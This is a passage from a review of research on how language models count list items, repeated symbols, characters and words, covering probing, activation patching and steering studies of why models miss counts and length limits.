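The pattern of errors is also evidence against a shared problem with the input. On common words, Qwen 32B was right for every list of 10 items, 5% of lists of 11, 75% of lists of 12, 25% of lists of 13, 85% of lists of 14 and no lists of 15. It usually answered 12 for 11 items and often 14 for 15. If its counting simply became less precise as lists grew, accuracy would not recover at 12 and 14. Gemma 27B, Qwen 14B and R1-Distill also did better on even lengths. Llama's wrong answers were almost always too low, and OLMo's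 clustered around a few numbers such as 8, 9 and 11. Models in the same family don't always share a pattern, since the smaller Gemma 9B lacked the bias toward even numbers.

To check whether Qwen 32B was counting chunks between spaces instead of items, Ait Hou and colleagues included one two-word phrase, such as "new york", in each list. When the number of items was even, 65% to 78% of the answers matched that number and at most 12.5% matched the number of chunks. Odd lengths are less informative. For example, when there were 11 items, the model mostly answered 12, which is the number of chunks but also its usual wrong answer for 11.

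The researchers then trained linear probes on each model's activations just before it answered, using 520 lists of common words. For the lists a model got wrong, the probe recovered the true number of items 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 7% of the time. A probe trained to recover the model's own wrong answer did so for only 40% to 76% of the same lists.

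The information needed for a correct answer was therefore usually present when the model gave a wrong one. The model may not have counted anything, though, since with one token per word the probe could have relied on position alone. When trained on lists of up to 10 items, the probe predicted about 10 for every longer list.

In Qwen, signs of the right digit appeared in the middle layers and faded in the late ones. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to counteract this by reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward layer. On lists they had not used to choose the layer, this corrected 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B. It corrected only 5.5% in Gemma 27B, which made the same kind of error, so similar mistakes in two models can apparently have different internal causes. Across the lists, the change made Qwen 32B less accurate overall, fixing 84 answers and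 spoiling 182.

Prompting Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo to list the items before giving the total worked far better, and all three were then right at least 97% of the time. They could identify and count the items in writing, so the fault lay in producing a total directly. Later training seems to have made this fault worse in Qwen 32B. The base model was already 47 percentage points more accurate on longer lists with an even number of items than on those with an odd number, and the gap was 77 points in the version trained to follow instructions. The researchers could not find what in the training data caused this.

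*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with lists that repeat a single word. In five small Llama and Qwen models, tokenization explained none of the failures.

### Characters, items and words in a written answer

Character limits are the usual quantitative instructions most affected by tokenization. To stay within 150 characters, a model needs the length of each token, though not its spelling, and the token's identification number gives neither. At about four characters per token, a 150-character text has about 37 tokens. Misjudging the length of one token by a single character is enough to miss an exact target, but not to exceed an upper limit if the model leaves some room.

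Tokenization should affect a request for five items much less. When the model writes a list, line breaks or numbers separate the items even more clearly than the spaces did in these experiments.

Words in generated text are probably more like list items than letters, because in English the token that begins a word usually includes the space before it. "Jupiter is the largest planet here." is likely to be six one-word tokens and a full stop, so merged tokens are a poor explanation for the extra word. But Ait Hou and colleagues excluded counting during generation from their study, and none of the other experiments here tested it.

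A direct test would keep the word limit the same and vary how many tokens the words take, for example by asking for 100 words of everyday prose and 100 words full of chemical names. A model that tracked tokens and converted words to tokens at the usual ratio of four tokens to three words would stop after about 133 tokens in both cases. In a text that averages two tokens per word, that is only 67 words. If the errors were the same for both kinds of text, tokenization would have little to do with missed word limits.

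## How many identical items models can count

In the list experiments, models counted random strings more accurately than common words, so their scores depended partly on the type of item. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, removed this effect by asking models to count repetitions of a single symbol. The median model configuration lost count at about 50 items, and the best one at 627.

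### How the test defines capacity

Dai and Fan asked each model how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and told it to return only an integer. They started with one item and asked once at every length, stopping when the model had clearly lost count or the sequence reached 3,000 items. They switched off tools so that no model could run a program to get the answer. Only the exact number counted as correct, so a model that guessed among four values around the true count would have less than one chance in a thousand of appearing reliable over 49 lengths.

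The first wrong answer is a poor measure of how far a model can count, because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model gave a correct answer at some length beyond its first mistake. Dai and Fan therefore fitted two accuracy rates to each whole record, p₁ for lengths up to a boundary and p₂ for lengths beyond it, with p₁ above one half and p₂ below. For a boundary after k of the n lengths, with c₁ correct answers up to that point and c₂ after it, the best estimates are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k). The log-likelihood of the record is then

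c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

The counting capacity is the boundary k that maximizes this value. Suppose a model counts correctly at every length up to 50 except 31, and incorrectly at every length from 51 to 70 except 60. The value peaks at k = 50, where p₁ is 0.98 and p₂ is 0.05, so the capacity is 50 even though the first error came at 31. Dai and Fan accept a boundary only if two rates fit the results clearly better than one.

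### Where models lose count

The study covers 205 models, many of them tested with reasoning both on and off. Each measurement ended when the model lost count, unless something else, such as running out of tokens, ended it first. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning counted to 627, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 518, GPT-5 to 101, GPT-4o to 50 and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to only 2. The study does not include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

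Capacity has grown slowly. The median was 35 for models released in 2023 (only four) and 56 for those released in 2026. Over the same period, the median context window, the amount of text a model can take in, grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Some newer models count far worse than their predecessors. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618, Opus 4.7 158 and Opus 4.8 133, although scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, rose across these releases.

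Accuracy falls sharply over a narrow range of item counts. Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time up to 313 items and at most 20% of the time by 345. In the models that Dai and Fan scanned repeatedly, the drop typically spanned about a tenth of the model's capacity. If models had a small, constant chance of a slip at each item, the number of items would have to grow sevenfold for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. Models therefore don't seem to lose count through slips that accumulate one by one.

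Repeated scans around the boundary usually gave similar results, but full scans of the same model could differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models mean little. A model's pattern of errors is distinctive enough to identify it. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that advertised access to several Claude models and found the same capacity and nearly the same answers under every Claude name they scanned. The operator confirmed that all of those names used a single model.

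Wrong answers beyond the boundary tend to be round numbers or off by a fixed amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors there. It made the same error when it had to write the number in words or as separate digits, so writing the final answer did not cause the error. When asked only for the last digit, it was right at 233 of 240 lengths up to 479, well past its usual boundary. It had lost a hundred but kept the rest of the count, though this may have happened in its reasoning text.

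Losing count also made models worse at following the format. About 8.6% of all replies were not a single integer, and most of these occurred beyond the boundary. Many were blank because the model had used all its allowed tokens on reasoning. In others, the model explained its counting step by step or copied the sequence back.

### The effect of the symbol and the separator

How many items some models can count depends on the symbol between them, which would not happen if they had a general method for counting items. Claude Sonnet 5 could count up to 89 "a"s separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The same change lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's limit from 370 to 42, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's stayed at about 350.

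Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator to measure how much counting capacity depends on the model. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, with a 95% interval from 50% to 88%. The combination accounted for 6%, and the rest came from random variation and effects specific to particular pairings of model and combination. The models' share was high partly because these models differ widely in capacity. Among six open models with more similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% and the combination for 30%.

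Across the 16 models, the number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation in capacity within a model. In one case, the section sign added only a tenth of a token per item but cut capacity by three quarters. Capacity therefore depends on surface details unrelated to quantity, which is hard to reconcile with a single general-purpose counter.

### Reasoning costs more and rarely helps

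Many models can answer immediately or reason first, using the same parameters. Dai and Fan could confirm from token use that switching reasoning off had worked for 77 of them. The median change in counting capacity from switching reasoning on was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens. Half of the changes were between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7, but a few were very large.

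| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

The figure for DeepSeek V3.2 is a lower bound because the model ran out of tokens before its counting clearly failed. The same happened to sixteen of the 77 models under the standard limit of 8,192 tokens. Dai and Fan repeated those scans with four times the limit, which moved the median change across all 77 models from zero to one item. Ten of the sixteen still had no settled capacity, so the full benefit of reasoning for them is unknown.

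Dai and Fan attribute the missing gain to the items being identical. A model cannot mark its prompt the way a person with a pencil can cross off each "a". After writing "37" in its reasoning, it has to find the 38th "a", which looks like all the others, and it could only identify that one if it already had the count. Kraus and colleagues removed a similar obstacle in their proofs by giving every position a unique label.

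Dai and Fan used a language model to help classify 697 written reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 247 of them, the model being tested wrote out its own copy of the sequence, or a numbered list, and reported the number at which it ended. Some copies ran far past the true end, and others stopped at a round number. One model counted to a thousand before writing "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000." In another 95 traces, the model divided the items into groups and got the size of the last group wrong.

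In 434 of the 697 traces, the answer did not follow from the visible reasoning at all. Some of these answers were still correct. One model stopped its tally at 93, then wrote that it would "settle on 198 as my count", which was the right number. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so these traces are imperfect evidence of how the models reached their answers.

Other long tasks support the explanation. Dai and Fan gave three models tasks in which every step has its own recognisable text, such as following a chain of words that point to one another, or adding a list of numbered changes to a total. Claude Sonnet 5 has a counting capacity of 89 identical items but followed chains of about 300 links. GPT-5.6 Terra has a capacity of 115, and both models kept running totals over at least 320 changes. Gemini 3.7 Flash was an exception. It counted identical items to 352 but lost its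 running total at 276 changes.

An experiment on copying fits the explanation less well. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the sequence into a tool call without counting it. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 identical items exactly, five times its counting capacity, so it could keep its place over that many items. In principle, it could have found the count by numbering the items as it copied them. The failed numbered lists in the traces suggest that inserting numbers disrupts the copying, but the experiment did not test this.

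### When the items can be told apart

Reasoning helps much more when a model can name what it has already counted. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 short records about cities in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count the records. Across 12 models or pairs of related models, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and zero for 20.

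The researchers examined the internal states of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B to find out why. When these models answered immediately, certain attention heads attended to all the records at once, and the internal states for neighbouring counts overlapped. A simple classifier given Qwen's state at one of ten records identified which record it was only 46% of the time. When Qwen reasoned, it listed the records one by one, attending mostly to the next record each time, and the same kind of classifier was right 98% of the time.

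Further interventions showed that the models used the written list to get the total. After Qwen finished its reasoning, Shan and colleagues blanked out its internal states for either the original records or the list. Qwen still gave the right total 97% of the time without the records, but only 1% of the time without the list. In lists without numbers, the researchers also replaced the state at one item with the state from the next item. Qwen then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials, as if it had already listed one more, so its internal states were tracking its place as it wrote.

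Listing can also fail, because the model has to find every record. If each search fails 1% of the time, a list of 20 records is complete only about 82% of the time. Searches fail more often in longer passages. With five records in 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy only from 33% to 43%.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, found a similar benefit in a task with repeated letters. They showed seven models 20 to 60 letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Immediate answers depended mainly on the last few letters and were about as accurate as guesses. When the models reasoned, they went back over the letters and wrote intermediate counts, and every part of the sequence influenced the answer about equally. When the models were told after each of ten games whether they had been right, their immediate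 answers became more confident and less accurate.

These letters repeat, so they are not fully distinguishable, but each one had its own turn, and the changing mixture of two letters probably helped the models keep their place. The sequences were also short enough for many models to count even when all the items are identical. The results are therefore compatible with those of Dai and Fan, who measured whether reasoning changes the point at which counting fails.

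Models can still miscount distinguishable items, though counting them does not always require visible reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen 32B was among the models that favoured even numbers in the tests by Ait Hou and colleagues, even though it had learned from another model's reasoning traces. Newer models do far better on short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 counted the items in lists of up to 20 correctly 78% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion.

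### What remains inside the model past the boundary

A model that miscounts might still represent the right number internally but fail to output it. To test this, Dai and Fan trained linear probes on six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Within each model's capacity, the best probe gave the exact count for 69% to 96% of sequences. It worked best in early layers and became less exact in layers closer to the output.

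Past the boundary, no probe gave the exact count more than 11% of the time. In five of the six models, the estimate from an early layer still rose as the sequence grew, but only a third to a half as fast as before. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose. The models thus kept a rough estimate of the count that did not reach the output. For the short lists in the previous section, probes recovered the exact number for most of the wrong answers, but for long runs of identical items, the exact count appears to be missing.

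Interventions give some idea of how these models keep count. Changing the probed quantity at the final token of the prompt had almost no effect on the answer. Changing it at every item, from the middle layers onward, shifted the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each change of one item. The answer did not shift in the other three, so the evidence that they use this quantity is only correlational.

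Dai and Fan also replaced the internal states of the last 8 to 12 items with states from a sequence of a different length, then added more items. Suppose the prompt contains 20 items, the new states come from a sequence of 30, and the researchers add 5. A model that continues counting from the new states answers 35, while one that relies on the text answers 25. Answers exactly matched the count expected from the new states in 10 of 13 trials for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b.

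The same replacement partly worked in Gemma on a task without counting, in which named objects swap places. When Gemma answered immediately, its answers often followed the replacement state. When it reasoned first, it reread the list of swaps and gave the true location in 38 of 39 cases. The list contains everything needed to work out the state again step by step, and each swap is easy to find. Across 13 models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the number of swaps they could follow by a median factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for the number of identical items they could count.

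### Does counting share a limit with other tasks?

If counting draws on a general ability to keep track of things, models should count less well while doing a second task. The May 2026 version of the paper, titled *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, concluded that problem-solving and counting compete for the same limited resource, and that models lack open-ended logical generalisation. The current version makes more cautious claims and treats the link between counting and longer work as a hypothesis.

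For the current version of their paper, Dai and Fan had Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solve a second problem in the same prompt as the counting task, and scanned each condition five times. Following a chain of words cut Claude's counting capacity from an average of 95 to 63, and all five scans agreed closely. Applying a rule to a grid lowered Gemini's capacity to 81% of its usual value, but a control text of the same length lowered it to 91%, and the scans varied too much to distinguish the two effects. In single scans, applying a rule to a row of digits had seemed to cut capacity by about a third, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the scans. Even when two tasks do interfere, the cause isn't necessarily a shared store.

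Across 24 models, counting capacity also correlates with the length of the software tasks a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, even after accounting for general ability. Dai and Fan found this correlation by searching through 66 benchmarks. It remained significant after correcting for that search, but it is uncertain whether knowing a model's counting capacity improves predictions of task length.

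### From counting a string to writing one

Claude Haiku 4.5 could count 132 identical letters without reasoning and GPT-4o mini about 25, yet both missed five-word limits. Both counts are far above five, so the models' counting capacity does not explain these misses.

A model's capacity for counting identical items may still overstate how many it can track in prose. When Dai and Fan mixed the target symbol with others, the six open models gave the right number immediately in only 10% to 48% of cases, at counts they handled easily when all the items were the same. Counting the words in one's own answer resembles the mixed task, since some tokens begin a word and others continue one or add punctuation. A target of 1,000 words exceeds every capacity in the study, so a model without a written counter could probably track its progress only roughly.

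Counting is also easier when writing than when reading, because the model only has to recognise when it has reached the limit and can choose the structure, for example ten paragraphs of 100 words. Of Dai and Fan's experiments, the copying one is closest to writing to a limit, because the model has to stop after the right number of items. However, when copying, it can follow the original one item at a time.

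Asking a model to write exactly 60 copies of "a" and, separately, a 60-word paragraph would help distinguish counting errors from planning errors. Repeating a letter needs no planning, so if the model got the letters right but missed the paragraph's word count, that would suggest it has trouble fitting sentences to the limit.

Reasoning fails on identical items for a reason that mostly doesn't apply when a model counts its own draft. In many of the failed traces, the model counted its own copy of the items instead of those in the prompt, but a word limit requires it to count its own text. The words in a draft also differ from one another, and the model can write a number beside each. Even unnumbered lists gave models a way to keep their place in Shan and colleagues' experiments, including when the researchers switched reasoning off and only asked for a list. A reasoning model's inability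 to count 100 identical letters therefore doesn't excuse its missing a limit of 100 words.

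## What models represent internally about counts and length

A model that gives a wrong count may still have the right one in its activations. In Ait Hou and colleagues' study, linear probes recovered the true number of items for most of the short lists that models miscounted, but probes did not recover the count for the long runs of identical symbols in Dai and Fan's study. To find out whether a model uses such a number, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes too. The best-documented count that a model both forms and uses is Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in a line of text, and even that is off by several characters.

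### Reading activations and changing them

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to this stream, and the network converts the final result into scores for the next token. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, so it can do some of the counting itself. If the stream has separate signals for the letters in different parts of a word, the probe can add them up and produce a total that the network never computed.

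Activation patching tests for use. Researchers run the network on two prompts with different answers, such as the number of a's in "apple" and the number of p's in "apple". They save the activations from the first run, copy one of them into the same place in the second run, and let the second run finish. If the output moves towards the first prompt's answer, the network uses something in that activation. The size of the effect is

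(patched − second) / (first − second),

where each term measures how strongly a run favours the first prompt's answer over its rivals. A value of 1 means that the copied activation had the full effect, and 0 means that it had none. A negative value means that it pushed the output away from the first prompt's answer.

In ablation, a related method, researchers replace an activation with zeros or its average. In steering, they add a fixed vector, often the direction a probe has found, to the residual stream while the model writes. Successful steering shows that adding the vector can control the output, but the model may not normally control its output that way. A large enough vector in an unrelated direction might also change the text.

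Two of the studies below also use the logit lens, which applies the network's final conversion to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This gives a provisional answer at each layer, although early layers may not encode answers in the form that the final conversion requires.

### Letter counts that do not reach the answer

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, along with the versions trained to follow instructions. Each prompt stopped just before the count, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", so the model had to answer in a single forward pass. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that, and the instruction-trained ones scored around 40%. Most of the models didn't seem to be counting. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered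 1, while the Llama ones spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

Probes did much better. The researchers trained one for each letter and tested it on words that were not in its training data. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, and they could recover the count even when the model's answer was wrong. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the researchers also probed the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Accuracy there stayed below 80%, so some information is lost between the word and the end of the prompt.

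It is less certain that the models had formed a count. The training and test words were different but could share endings, so a probe could use "-ness" to predict that a word has at least two s's. When the researchers also kept tokens from appearing in both sets, probes still predicted the number of letters within a token with more than 90% accuracy in Qwen's early layers. The model clearly represents spelling, but the probe may have computed the whole-word total from that spelling.

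The logit lens showed the wrong answer becoming more probable than the right one in the last layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual "1" by about 30%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the corresponding increase was 7%, nearly all from the final feed-forward layer. The researchers describe these late components as a circuit that suppresses the right answer. A simpler description is that they favour a default answer regardless of the word, which helps when the right answer is 1. The measurements covered only prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to become more probable at some point in the model.

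Patching showed small effects, each below 5%, across many layers, but no attention head that specialises in carrying the count to the end of the prompt. One head in Qwen's last layer had a negative effect of 10% to 15%, which supports the idea that late components do some harm. The researchers did not try to repair the errors, so it is unknown whether removing these components would produce right answers.

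### Ten apples counted as eight

To remove spelling as a factor, Venkatesh asked models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples, where each "apple" was a single token. The models always chose their most probable token, so every run gave the same answer.

| Model | Ten apples, spaces | Ten apples, commas | Ten different words, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
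| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Venkatesh then trained probes on 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples. In Llama 1B, the probes' predictions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the true counts (an R² above 0.99) from the first layer on. Over this range, an R² of 0.99 means a typical error of about 0.4, so rounding would usually give the right number.

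Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly but fail to produce it. The probes are weak evidence for this, because they could have relied on position alone, as with the lists of common words. Varying the amount of text before the list would show whether the probes rely on count or position.

The interventions are more informative, and their results differ between models. In Llama 1B, a feed-forward layer 87.5% of the way through the network writes the wrong answer. According to the logit lens, the provisional answer is 12 before this layer and 8 after it, for every list length tested from 8 to 15. The layer therefore replaces one fixed number with another, and there is no sign that the model was about to give the correct answer of 10 for a ten-item list. Setting the layer's output to zero never corrected an error, and it changed the model's correct answer for a list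 of eight apples to 7.

Llama 3B is a better example of a count that gets blocked. For ten apples, the provisional answer was 10 before a late feed-forward layer and 14 after it. Venkatesh replaced this layer's output with its average over lists of different words. The model then gave the right number for 8, 9 and 11 apples, and was off by one for 10, 12 and 15. Information close to the true count must have been available in the rest of the network, but this layer's normal output kept it from reaching the answer.

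The errors also depend on the format. Llama 3B counted ten apples correctly when line breaks or vertical bars separated them, or when the question began with "how many". Llama 1B counted ten copies of the digit "1" correctly but not ten copies of "cat". A learned association between a run of repeated words and a particular number would explain this better than a general inability to count to ten. Each result comes from a single prompt, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

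Even the two models that counted ten apples correctly failed when a banana replaced one of the apples. The correct count was then 9, but Qwen 3B still answered 10 and Qwen 7B answered 8. In 10 of Qwen 3B's 36 layers, the banana got two to four times as much attention as an apple, so the model detected the difference but did not correct its count.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text, a model has to recognise when the next word would not fit and produce a line break instead. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The prompt never stated the width, but by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

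In their main example, the line width is 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That uses 42 characters and leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so it has to go on a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would have fitted.

The model first estimates how many characters the line contains so far. It learned the lengths of tokens in training and stores them in the embeddings, and attention heads in the first layer combine them into the estimate. Near the start of a line, such a head attends mostly to the preceding line break. Further along, its attention spreads to recent tokens, so the share that still goes to the line break indicates how many tokens have passed. The head in effect multiplies this number by four, the average number of characters per token, and corrects the result if recent tokens are unusually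 long or short. The line break plays the same role as the unique marker in the theoretical constructions.

Each head covers only part of the range, and the network adds up their outputs. Five heads in the first layer estimate the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

The model represents a line's character count as a position along a curve that twists through about six dimensions of its activation space. A straight line would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbours to represent 150 distinct counts, and the curve avoids both. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features, each active over part of the range, such as 35 to 55 characters. These ranges get wider at higher counts, so the model represents the length of long lines less precisely than that of short ones.

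A linear probe after the second layer has an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would still leave a typical error of 5.3 characters. A second kind of probe, trained to pick one of the 150 counts, was off by about 5.

The second step compares the count with the width. The activations at each line break contain the length of the line that just ended. Some attention heads transform the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Their attention to the line break therefore peaks when the current line is nearly full. A single head would respond about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish the two cases.

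In the last step, late in the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, 91% of the time it scored a place that needed a line break higher than one that didn't. In the example, signals for "aluminum" and for the approaching edge activate a feature that makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

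Interventions confirm that the model uses this count. Removing the six-dimensional part of the activations had a large effect on predictions only where a line break came next. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers disrupt it. In listings of changes to source code, the string "@@" can mark a new place to start counting. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break, and the model no longer predicted a break there. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and most lowered the probability of a break only moderately. The few that had a stronger effect were mostly code symbols or separators, such as ">>" and "||". An "@@" could also mislead the model when they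 asked it directly which of two lines was longer.

Line breaking is easier than meeting a word limit because a line can end mid-sentence, so the model doesn't have to plan an ending that fits. Models also get far more practice at it, since every wrapped line in the training text is an example of where to break. Texts that state their own word count and then meet it are presumably much rarer. Haiku's success is therefore good evidence that a transformer can learn to compare a running count with a limit, but it doesn't show that assistants have learned to do this for words.

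### Line breaking in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of this work on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. It measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged, and trained probes on every layer to estimate the number of characters since the last break.

| Model | R² of the best probe | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|---|
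| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size |
| Pythia 160M | 0.744 | 36.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.724 | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.852 | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.868 | 77.9% |

Size alone does not explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 model has more parameters than Pythia 410M but did far worse. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more, including how much wrapped text they contain. The two Pythia models show that a probe is a poor guide to behaviour, since the count was slightly easier to read from the smaller model but the larger one predicted nearly twice as many breaks correctly.

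The strongest models had the same kind of curve as Haiku. In all the open models, however, the probes worked best in the third layer or later, and in one Gemma model not until layer 18. T-Tech did not intervene on the activations, so its results don't show that these models use the count as Haiku does.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this in Llama 3.1 8B. On text wrapped at widths of up to 300 characters, the model's line breaks missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. Ordinary training on the task reduced the error to 4.6. The researchers then tried training that gave no feedback on the model's output and only rewarded moving its internal character counts closer to an evenly spaced helix. This also reduced the error, to 7.3 characters, so improving the internal count improved the behaviour.

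Todd and colleagues also used this method on questions such as which month comes four months after June, and accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when they copied only the improved number representations into the original model, its accuracy was just 37.3%, so most of the gain must have come from other changes that the training made. The same could be true of line breaking, in which case an imprecise count was only part of what held the model back.

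### Estimates of length before and during writing

A model could control the length of its answer using a count of what it has written, an estimate of what remains, or both. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for the count in models that were shortening sentences. Given the second layer's attention output, a small neural network could predict how many tokens the model had written, with an R² of up to 0.99 in Llama 2 7B. Length control was best when the prompt stated both the original length and the number of tokens to keep. This prompt did not make the count easier to predict from the full set of activations, which suggests that it improved length control in some other way.

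Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tried to predict the length of a whole response before the model had written any of it. They trained small nonlinear probes on the prompt's activations in four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and in their instruction-trained versions. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual number of tokens for the instruction-trained models, and less strongly for the base models. The probes worked best in the middle layers, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that planned length becomes readable around layer 10 in the models they trained with LARFT.

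When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much less accurate than those from the probes. A model therefore can't easily report the length information that a probe can read from it, so asking it to predict its word count before writing is unlikely to help much.

Dong and colleagues call this planning, but a prompt often indicates how long a typical answer would be. A question about the importance of the oceans typically calls for several paragraphs, and a network that represents the topic and type of question also represents clues to length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) tested how well such clues predict length. They trained linear probes on three models of similar size and compared the probes with a baseline that always guesses the median length. At the end of the prompt, the probes' error on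 natural text was between 0.57 and 0.88 of the baseline's, depending on the model and dataset.

For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe missed the length by 42.3 tokens on average and the baseline missed it by 58.7. A simple statistical model that saw only the words and length of the prompt missed by 50.5, achieving half the probe's improvement over the baseline. The other half must come from less obvious information in the activations.

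No probe at this point could have been exact, because the length of the answer was not yet fixed. Merzouk and colleagues had the model answer each problem ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Each answer differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The estimate improved during writing. A probe that read the activations at each token was off by 36.6 tokens, averaged over all positions in the answers, compared with 44.0 for counting down from the first estimate.

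The estimate can also rise as the model writes. When Qwen3 4B wrote "Wait" in its solution, usually before reconsidering a step, the predicted remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, but it barely changed at comparable positions. The model may have represented internally that more work was coming, or the probe may just have learned that long passages tend to follow the word "Wait".

A model may be able to stop in the right place even when a probe predicts its output length poorly. In one test, Merzouk and colleagues asked models to count from 0 to a given number, so the prompt fixed the length of the answer. The probe for Llama was still off by 29.7 tokens. But the model can finish this task without estimating its total length, because it only has to compare the number it has just written with the one in the prompt.

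### Steering the length

Merzouk and colleagues also tested whether their probe's direction could control length. They added it to layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B at every step while the model solved the school mathematics problems. Without steering, the solutions averaged 227 tokens. Negative steering shortened them to as little as 155, and positive steering lengthened them to as much as 283. The text remained fairly natural, as measured by the likelihood the model assigned to it, but the researchers did not check whether the solutions were still correct.

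They chose this layer and range after trying three layers, and the other two worked much less well. At layer 16, a moderate positive push made 67% of the solutions run on until they reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. At layer 8, the same push made them shorter instead of longer. The study also did not test random directions for comparison, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network in general. Merzouk and colleagues note that controlling length in this way does not show that the model normally uses the estimate.

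Moon and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on Llama 2 13B. They multiplied the few values in the second layer's attention output that best predicted the number of tokens written so far. With the most detailed length prompt, negative factors made summaries longer and positive factors made them shorter. With the less detailed prompts, positive factors did not shorten the summaries. Multiplying the values least related to length changed little, so the effect was specific to the values they had identified.

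In both studies, the interventions made texts longer or shorter on average but did not make them end at a chosen number. The estimates are also too coarse for that. An error of 42 tokens is about 32 words, so an assistant that relied on such an estimate could easily write 70 or 130 words when asked for 100. To write exactly 100, it would need something like Haiku's comparison of a running count with a limit, but more precise. None of these studies looked for such a comparison in a model writing to a word limit.

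## How often assistants meet limits on words, items and format

Current assistants nearly always return a requested data format such as JSON, and the best can include thousands of required words in one report. Assistants still often get the length wrong. Five models from the past year or so usually missed a requested story length by more than 10%, and some leading models exceed a 3,000-word limit almost every time. Benchmarks differ in how close a response must be to the target to count as a success, so similar scores can mean quite different things.

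### From IFEval to IFBench

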